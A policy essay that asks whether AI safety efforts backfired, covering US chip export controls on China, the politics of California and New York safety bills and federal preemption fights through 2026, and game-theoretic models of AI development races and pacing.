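Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years against the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure. A year later he said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast, and he told a podcast that conceding it did the United States a disservice. He had an obvious interest in opposing the controls. One investment bank has forecast that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in a year (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

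Huang's evidence about sales is still useful, and Nvidia did lose customers. But by then China was also turning down chips that Nvidia had permission to sell, probably in part because Chinese officials had learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. Because of these refusals, lifting the controls would no longer win the market back.

Huawei benefits when people believe the controls have failed, because that belief weakens support for them in Washington and attracts customers and subsidies in China. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, predicted in March 2023 that sanctions would lead to the rebirth of China's chip industry. But its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind American ones. Ren's statement is more credible because it did not help Huawei.

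Supporters of the controls have interests as well. American AI developers would benefit if their Chinese competitors ran short of chips.

### Did scarcity make Chinese models better?

Chinese AI models have stayed close to American ones. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The first figure comes from general benchmarks, on which Chinese models may perform better than they do in practical use, and both figures exclude any models that American companies have built but not released.

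One explanation is that a chip shortage forced Chinese engineers to use the chips they had more efficiently. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), published by the AI model host Hugging Face, argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the methods that Chinese developers have since shared publicly. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, the chips with deliberately slow connections. To keep the processors busy, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and scheduled the calculations so that data could move while they ran. They also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which are faster to process and take up less memory.

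The work on communication addresses a problem that the export controls created. The other savings would have been worthwhile without the controls, because every developer wants to get more from its chips. American companies, which have far more chips, have also become much more efficient.

In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the embargo on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. He also guessed that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs, training methods and use of data were less efficient. The controls had by then been in place for nearly two years. DeepSeek narrowed that gap soon afterwards, which suggests that, at least at first, it was catching up on efficiency rather than pulling ahead because of scarcity.

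Later statements from Chinese developers are similar. When DeepSeek published its V3.2 model in December 2025, it attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. The next month Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to next-generation research, while serving existing customers used up most of his own team's. Developers have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, because it excuses weak results, but they also pay to relieve it. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne.

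### Advancing despite the controls

Chinese developers could also still get foreign chips under the export controls. They legally bought H800s until October 2023 and weaker Nvidia chips after that, and they also stockpiled, rented and smuggled chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that the country has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of that comes from chips supplied by Chinese companies or computing power rented through the cloud. The rest comes from chips bought legally from foreign companies or smuggled in. The total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute.

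Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. The article does not describe the signs, so the claim needs better evidence. An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China, which would often have been legal before the November rule.

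An eighth of the world's compute is plenty for a single training run. Kaplan stated in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were below 10^26 operations, and a run of that size would take 100 days on only about 1% of ChinaTalk's estimated total. That helps to explain why Chinese models can stay close behind the best American ones while Chinese companies complain of a shortage. The companies have to share the chips among many developers, use most of them to serve customers, and run thousands of experiments on the rest. They may also struggle to gather enough good chips in one place. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

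Copying also helps followers catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on answers from their models. Training on a leader's answers saves a follower much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, especially when the leader is only a few months ahead and sells access to anyone. Published research helps in the same way. But neither copying nor published research can put China in the lead, and both would be possible without a chip shortage.

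Chip scarcity probably made Chinese developers somewhat more efficient, but other sources of compute and knowledge probably mattered more. If scarcity alone greatly improved efficiency, companies with plenty of chips could get the same benefit by giving each team fewer of them.

### Rebound for chips

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's access to AI chips is measured in units of 1% of Nvidia's annual output. Without controls, Chinese companies would buy 15 units from Nvidia and Huawei would make 1, for a total of 16. The controls stop Nvidia's sales, and the loss of foreign machines and parts halves Huawei's output to 0.5. In response, Huawei expands production to 4 units, close to the estimates for 2026, and Chinese companies rent or smuggle another 4.

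If each quantity doubles every year, having half as much means being a year behind.

| Measure | No controls | Controls, no reaction | Controls and reactions | Direct delay | Acceleration | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in China | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 12 months | 36 months | 300% |
| AI compute available to Chinese companies | 16 | 0.5 | 8 | 60 months | 48 months | 80% |

In this example, the controls backfire on chip production, because China reaches any given level of output two years earlier than it would have without them. They still work for compute, where China has half as much as it would have had and is a year behind. The table therefore has one row that supports Huang and another that supports defenders of the controls.

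Over a longer period the second row could change. Suppose that by the early 2030s China would have 16 units of compute without controls, 2 with controls but no reaction, and 20 with controls and the reactions to them. The direct delay would then be 36 months and the acceleration about 40 months, so rebound would be 111% and Chinese companies would have more compute than if they had kept buying from Nvidia.

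For the export controls to increase China's computing power, its chip industry has to make up for the chips China would have bought without them, which would have been better and far more numerous than those it imported in 2024. Bernstein expects Chinese production capacity to exceed domestic demand by 2028, which suggests this could happen. But demand for Chinese chips depends on their price and quality, so China could make more chips than its companies want and still have less computing power than it would have got from Nvidia. Epoch forecasts that Huawei will remain three to four years behind through 2030, which makes it unlikely that the controls will increase China's computing power before then. If Chinese companies can make both HBM and EUV machines in volume by 2030, that forecast will probably prove too pessimistic about Huawei.

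### Rebound for models

The direct delay is harder to guess for models because compute is only one ingredient. Suppose the best Chinese model would be one month behind the best American one without controls, and that controls would add 12 months if nobody reacted. If the actual gap is three months, as Raschka estimates, the net delay is two months. Reactions have then cancelled 10 of the 12 months, so rebound is 83%. If the gap is six and a half months, as Epoch estimates for cybersecurity, the net delay is five and a half months and rebound is 54%.

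The assumed 12 months affects the estimated size of the rebound but not whether the controls have backfired. They have backfired for Chinese models only if the gap would have been larger with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. That is hard to believe in the short run, because what Chinese developers learned from having fewer chips would have to help them more than several million extra chips would, and those developers have kept asking for Nvidia's chips.

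Some of China's reaction to the American controls has lengthened the delay they began. Partly to guarantee orders for Chinese chipmakers, the Chinese government kept 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, with computing power equal to about a fifth of what ChinaTalk estimates the whole country has. These import limits help accelerate Chinese chipmaking, but they further delay Chinese models in 2026 and so make rebound smaller.

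In the long run, export controls could help Chinese AI developers if China's chip industry ends up giving them more compute than they would have had without the controls. Whether that matters depends on when the most important AI systems arrive. Someone who expects them before 2030 can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2033 in exchange for a delay now, while someone who expects them in the 2040s has much more reason to worry about it.

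### The frontier outside China

American companies build the most advanced AI models, so delaying Chinese models does not directly slow progress at the frontier. The controls may even have sped it up a little. TSMC and its suppliers can make only so many advanced chips, and Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. This is why Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected that losing Chinese sales would not reduce the company's total revenue. Chips that Chinese companies cannot buy therefore go to other customers, often American AI developers.

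If China would otherwise have bought 15% of Nvidia's output, export controls leave other customers with about 18% more chips than they would have had (100 ÷ 85). With frontier compute growing fourfold a year, that equals about six weeks of growth. The real gain is probably smaller, because Nvidia would have ordered more production if it had been selling to China all along, some of the extra chips went to companies far from the frontier, and Chinese companies rented some of them. Any methods that Chinese engineers discovered because of the shortage and then published would add to the gain, since an American company can use DeepSeek's methods on many times more chips than DeepSeek has.

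Under the definition that applies to AI as a whole, the controls would have backfired if they sped up the frontier by even a few weeks, even if every Chinese model came out later. That should concern people who supported the controls to slow AI down, unless they expect the United States to use its longer lead to go more slowly. Most of the officials who designed the controls wanted the United States to be further ahead, so this outcome would not trouble them.

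Apart from any months gained or lost, they have reason to care about Chinese chipmaking because it affects how easily governments could enforce a worldwide limit on AI. Nearly all of the best AI chips now depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so governments could start with those companies. If the controls help China build a complete supply chain of its own, any such limit will need China's agreement, and inspectors will have many more factories to watch.

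## US safety legislation and the political reaction to it

Proposals to regulate AI in the US provoked a reaction from American AI companies and their investors, as export controls had in China. By March 2025 the governor of California had vetoed a major AI safety bill, President Trump had repealed President Biden's order on AI, and companies were asking the federal government to override state laws. At that point, advocates of safety rules seemed to have ended up with fewer rules than if they had kept quiet. By December 2026, however, the industry's main campaign network had lost every competitive race it entered in the midterm elections, and members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

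### Biden's order and California's SB 1047

Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, but did not stop them from training or releasing any model. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models before release and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. The California Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute.

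Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the prospect of the bill becoming law set off an intense lobbying campaign. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill regulated models instead of malicious uses of them. Opponents came to outnumber supporters by more than three to one in a legislative tally cited by Pluribus News. The opponents included members of Congress and the mayor of San Francisco. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

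The legislature approved a softened version of the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In a message quoted by The Hill, he argued that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### How a bill can strengthen its opponents

A bill that regulates a handful of companies gives each of them a strong reason to fight it. They already employ lawyers and lobbyists, and they can estimate what it would cost them. The bill would protect far more people, but most of them have never heard of it. Its supporters may therefore need years to organise against companies that can do so in weeks. If the bill fails in the meantime, its opponents keep their donors and political allies and can use them to attack other rules.

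Some of SB 1047's opponents wanted more than a veto. "We should make laws like SB 1047 illegal," one wrote in the newsletter From the New World, announcing a draft federal law that would override such bills. In May 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period moratorium", during which Congress would block most new AI rules while it studied which were necessary. In testimony that June, Thierer (2024) cited California's bill as one reason for the moratorium, along with a new Colorado law, Biden's order and competition from China.

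A year later a version of the idea nearly became law. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI (reproduced in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*). Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls SB 1047 "likely a major inspiration" for this campaign, though its sources disagree about who was behind it. A political consultant described a coordinated effort by technology companies facing bills in several states. A lobbyist called the clause a "fluke" that came from a16z, which had less experience in Washington and asked for everything it wanted.

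The clause gave other people a reason to organise. By one advocacy group's count, it threatened more than 200 state laws, including laws against deepfakes and rent-setting software. Forty state attorneys general, dozens of Republican governors and other officials, and more than 140 civil society groups opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The attempt also made it harder for Democrats in Congress to oppose state rules. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had helped defeat SB 1047. When New York's legislature passed its own safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, supporters feared that the state's two US senators would press for a veto. Neither took a position, even in private. The consultant attributed this to how toxic the issue had become.

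### The change of president, China and ordinary lobbying

Trump would almost certainly have repealed Biden's order whatever happened in California. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and on the day Trump did so, he also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders. The order may have turned some people against Biden, since a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave his AI policy as one of their reasons for backing Trump, along with cryptocurrency and taxes. But AI policy is very unlikely to have decided the 2024 election.

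The idea of overriding state laws predates the change of president. Thierer had already proposed it, and more than six weeks before the election, an article in The Washington Times (2024) urged Congress to override California. The election made it possible to pass such a clause in the House. Jason Van Beek, who lobbied against the moratorium, told Obsolete that the idea gained real momentum when the new administration invited companies to comment on its AI plans.

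Opponents could have used the China argument against any AI rule, even without SB 1047. In 2024 Thierer warned that China would win if "fear-based policies" held America back, and he made much the same case to a House committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). DeepSeek's success in January 2025 probably made the argument more persuasive. But Obsolete points out that China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States did.

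Ordinary lobbying explains more of the campaign. By Thierer's count, American legislators introduced 743 AI bills in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* cites Colorado's law on AI used in hiring, healthcare and housing as one example of why state action became so contentious. Companies facing fifty different sets of rules would have asked for a single national set even if Wiener had never written his bill.

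Companies seldom ask for no rules at all. In a history of federal overrides, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that Congress rarely cancels state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. It tends to act when an industry fears the growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. The 2025 clause offered no federal rule, and overconfidence after the election explains that omission better than anything in SB 1047 does.

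SB 1047 therefore probably brought the override campaign forward and gave it a well-known example, but the campaign would have had plenty of others.

### Safety laws in California and New York

Judging whether SB 1047 backfired requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had proposed it, not if Newsom had signed it. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it mostly requires companies to disclose their safety practices rather than telling them which practices to adopt. Another article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

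The fight over SB 1047 therefore probably made the later law, SB 53, weaker than the original bill, but it also made its passage more likely. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice, and their report influenced SB 53. If nobody had proposed SB 1047, California might well have had no law on frontier models by 2025.

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after obtaining changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Republicans in Congress had just failed for the second time to override state AI laws. According to Bullock (2025), they began a last-minute attempt on 20 November to add an override to the annual defence bill and gave up within two weeks. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that by twice seeking an override without a meaningful federal standard, the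 industry and its allies strengthened the groups that wanted regulation.

That month Trump signed an order threatening lawsuits and funding cuts against states that restricted AI. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that state legislators held back at first, but decided the order was ineffective when the Justice Department did not sue. The push against state rules seems to have reduced the number of new ones, at least for those months.

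### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Bellan (2025) reports that the network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

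The network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary of June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First, a rival network with large donations from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Piper (2026) writes in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores gained support after the attacks began. He still lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

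Supporters of regulation had also become better funded than the industry. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million of spending by super PACs that wanted stricter rules and $27.9 million by those that wanted lighter ones. In the November midterms, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Wiener, who took the retiring Pelosi's San Francisco seat.

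Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, however, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. In an exit poll she cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though many of them might have chosen the same candidate anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

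### The bills of December 2026

After the 99–1 vote, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that any new override of state laws would have a realistic chance only if it came with substantial federal rules. The history of the FRONTIER Act fits this prediction. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had promoted the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill they introduced in July combined uniform national standards with independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's latest version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

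Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which they say would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Neither bill would override stronger state laws.

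None of the three is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Hashim, who favours strong regulation, expects a tough bill to pass in early 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. It would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, also expect Democrats to divide over what to do.

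Congress could pass a weaker bill instead. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger rules. If so, a company founded to promote AI safety could do more to loosen federal policy than the reaction to SB 1047 did.

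### How the verdict changes with the date

| Date of judgement | Rules for frontier developers | Efforts to override state laws |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden's order in force, SB 1047 vetoed | Proposals by analysts and commentators |
| March 2025 | Biden's order repealed | Companies lobbying the new administration |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act passed but not signed | Ten-year ban approved by the House |
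| December 2025 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act signed | Two defeats in Congress, then Trump's order |
| December 2026 | State laws still in place, three federal bills proposed | None in those three bills against stronger state laws |

In June 2025, there was a good case that the push for safety rules had backfired politically. The federal executive order had been revoked, California had no frontier AI law, and a pending Senate vote could have barred states from enforcing one until 2035. Eighteen months later, two large states had such laws, and Congress was debating how strict a federal law should be.

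The later verdict could still be wrong, because SB 1047's supporters took a real risk in early 2024, even though it turned out well. Opponents of the ban had worried that Senate leaders would put it back at the last moment even if the vote to remove it succeeded. If that had happened, the same decision by SB 1047's supporters would have helped to provoke a disaster for their own cause.

Early campaigning for safety legislation contributed little to the change in political mood in 2026. When a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding standards in September, it cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts. Anger about data centres and the Democratic wave also mattered, and neither had much to do with SB 1047. The early campaigning may have helped mainly by leaving experienced organisers and draft laws ready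 for when voters began to care.

### Did looser policy make models arrive sooner?

Even in early 2025, when policy was loosest, the change in the rules probably had little effect on the pace of AI. Biden's order had required reports but no delays, and SB 1047 and the ten-year ban never took effect. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it might have added only weeks of delay, because the largest developers were already testing their models before release.

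The timing also does not fit the idea that a political reaction to safety legislation sped up AI development. The speed-up that Epoch AI found began in April 2024, when Biden's order was in force and the California Senate had not yet voted on SB 1047. The later acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributed mostly to AI's help with research, began around October 2025, just after Newsom signed SB 53.

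Showing that the reaction sped up a model would require evidence that a rule had been holding something back. A company's records might show that it had planned an extra month of testing, dropped the plan after the repeal, and released the model a month early. That would prove an earlier release but not an earlier capability, which would require records showing that the company started a training run sooner, or bought more chips, because it expected lighter regulation. Researchers could also compare companies' spending plans before and after each political event. If expected regulation mattered, planned spending should have risen after the veto and fallen after the 99–1 vote, after accounting for other news at the time.

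Politics is more likely to change the pace of AI development through data-centre policy, which affects how much computing power companies can build. Trump's administration has tried to speed up data-centre construction, but this was probably not a reaction to safety campaigns, because Biden had ordered agencies to do the same in his last week in office. Restrictions could have a larger effect. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, and technology shares fell on fears that the Democrats' victory would slow building. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. That would cause a far longer delay than Biden's AI safety order or SB 1047 could have, although companies would offset part of it by building in other states or abroad.

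## The mechanisms the cases share and where they differ

The actions in these seven cases ranged from warning investors to restricting exports, but critics of each one claim that other people reacted to it in a way that sped something up.

| What people did | Their aim | What critics say sped up | Who reacted | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned investors and founders about AI (2010–2015) | Safer development of advanced AI | DeepMind, OpenAI and later large language models | Investors and entrepreneurs who believed the warnings | Weeks or months for money, about five years for GPT-3 |
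| Founded Anthropic (2020–2021) | More careful development | The launch of ChatGPT, then rivalry over releases | OpenAI | About two years after the founding, but two weeks after a rumour |
| Developed RLHF (from 2017) | AI that does what people intend | Chatbots the public could use | AI companies and their customers | About five years |
| Called for a six-month pause (March 2023) | Delay, and common safety rules | Investment and rival laboratories | Investors and developers | No clear reaction |
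| Dismissed Sam Altman (November 2023) | A chief executive the directors could trust | OpenAI's releases and fundraising | OpenAI's staff, Microsoft and investors | Five days for his return, up to two years for the restructuring |
| Restricted chip exports to China (from 2018) | Slower Chinese AI and chipmaking | China's chip industry | Chinese officials, chip buyers and toolmakers | About a year for the first substitutions, seven for large market shares |
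| Proposed or imposed US safety rules (2023–2024) | Testing and reporting by developers | A campaign against AI rules, and through it AI development | AI companies and their investors | Months for lobbying, about a year for a vote in Congress |

### Five ways to provoke a reaction

People who warn against a technology also draw attention to it, and this matters most when few others are discussing it. Elon Musk's early investment in DeepMind is the clearest case.

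People who distrust the leading company may add a competitor. OpenAI's founders did this in answer to Google, and Anthropic's in answer to OpenAI.

RLHF sped up chatbot development by making chatbots usable rather than by causing alarm, and companies adopted it because customers liked the results. Export controls shielded Chinese suppliers from foreign competition, which gained them customers who had preferred foreign products. Opponents of SB 1047, the California safety bill, organised to fight it and went on working against other AI rules after the governor vetoed it.

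Several cases fit more than one of these descriptions. The founding of Anthropic added a competitor, but OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a rumour about an unreleased Anthropic chatbot, and that effect is closer to drawing attention. The early warnings drew attention and then produced a competitor.

Altman's dismissal fits the shared pattern worst. It did organise opponents, faster than any bill has, and it led Ilya Sutskever to start another laboratory. But critics mainly argue that it removed a restraint on OpenAI, which could speed up AI even if no rival reacted. The pause letter also fits badly, because although it was the sort of action that draws attention, nobody has shown that it drew any money. Export controls also left more chips for American AI developers, an effect that didn't depend on China reacting.

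The mechanisms also speed up different things. A new competitor can advance the frontier of AI capabilities, while a more usable product mostly affects releases and revenue. Protected demand builds up supply in a country that is behind in AI, and organised opponents change the rules.

The cases are also not independent of each other. ChatGPT appears in three of them because it depended on the founding of OpenAI, on RLHF to make it pleasant to use, and on a rumour about Anthropic that led to its early release. Adding up the months of acceleration claimed for each case would therefore count some months two or three times.

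### More teams and more knowledge

Researchers have used game theory to work out when competition makes developers take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

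A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e ÷ µ. Against this, it adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

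s = µ ÷ (e × n)

When µ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care how dangerous its own AI would be. But lowering its safety level still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals.

Knowledge makes things worse in this example:

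| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e = 1, its safety level equals its lead over the second team. The average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, which gives the risks in the bottom row.

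Adding teams can lower the risk. If research skill matters far more than corner-cutting (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the formulas give a risk of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

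The race model doesn't include time, so it can estimate risk but not how many months sooner AI would arrive. If a higher winning score means an earlier finish, though, adding teams would bring AI forward in two ways. In the example where the teams have no information, going from two teams to five raises the average winning score from 0.17 to 0.63. Weaker precautions account for 0.30 of the increase, and the rest comes from the greater chance that at least one team is very capable.

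OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders could answer that the teams in this race all have the same attitude to risk, whereas they were adding a safer team. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines government subsidies for a safety-conscious developer and finds that they do not reliably improve safety unless that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors. Being somewhat more careful than Google or OpenAI may therefore not have been enough.

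Later work also qualifies the conclusion about knowledge. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states which learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but may drastically reduce safety to win if they are close. In the paper's model, public knowledge is usually less risky than private knowledge, and races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

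### When safer technology invites more risk

RLHF involved no new competitor, so we can learn little about it from these races. It more closely resembles risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models this with two rival states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

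In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the AI has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold off for now. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still waits, but the leader deploys a weaker version. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. So researchers who reduced the danger from just above 17% to just below it would make a disaster more likely overall, though a much larger reduction would still make one less likely. Those percentages depend on the other numbers in the example, but the pattern appears across many settings.

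Greater enmity between rivals generally increases the danger, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already willing to deploy the riskiest version and have less room to become more reckless.

Robert Trager and four colleagues developed a related account for AI companies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can wipe out the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies respond by building more powerful and riskier systems. An increase in total risk is possible in theory, but it requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Safety research can lose much of its value this way without backfiring, as with rebound in energy use. If a breakthrough should cut the risk from 20% to 10% but companies' reactions leave it at 16%, rebound is 60%.

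Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge grows at a fixed rate, so making the technology safer affects when states use it but not when they learn to build it. RLHF seems to have had a similar effect, since it brought forward the release of public chatbots more than it advanced frontier capabilities.

### When a leading firm slows down

The races described so far leave out the choice AI companies debated in 2026, whether to slow down while watching what a rival did. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this choice with two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which includes alignment research and institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

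There is no risk of disaster while neither firm's AI is ahead of safety. Once the better AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk never falls as that AI gets further ahead, and usually rises. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. The firms care only about profits, so they ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

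Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In "racing", both firms always go at full speed. In "pacing", a firm that is behind goes at full speed, but a leader may stop and wait. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, they advance together only as fast as safety does. A pattern can last if neither firm would gain by departing from it while the other kept to it. Which one lasts depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how much the danger of disaster reduces the value of racing.

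| Effective hazard | What can last | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower limit comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing. When they advance together, each firm's profits grow only at rate α − β, so a moderate danger is enough to make pacing better for both. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. That firm loses at the full rate α when it holds back, so only a greater danger makes it slow down.

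In the middle range, the same two firms could either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader's AI is level with safety and its rival is slightly behind. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, measured against its current profits. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, which is 1.5% less than from racing at once. If the rival joins it in pacing, their formulas give about 0.370, which is 7% more.

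Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about countries. They argue that racing to AGI makes a rival more likely to race too, so a country cannot treat its rival's choice as fixed. Supporters of a race treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. In the paper's illustration, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0.

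Even when pacing can last, the leader does not always pause. If its AI is only slightly ahead of safety research, it may stop and let its rival catch up, or race a little further and then stop. If its AI is far ahead, it keeps racing, because a pause would have to be very long, the AI it had already built would remain dangerous throughout, and the firm would give up years of growth. This suggests that companies will find it easier to pause before they get far ahead of safety research than afterwards, when the danger is greater.

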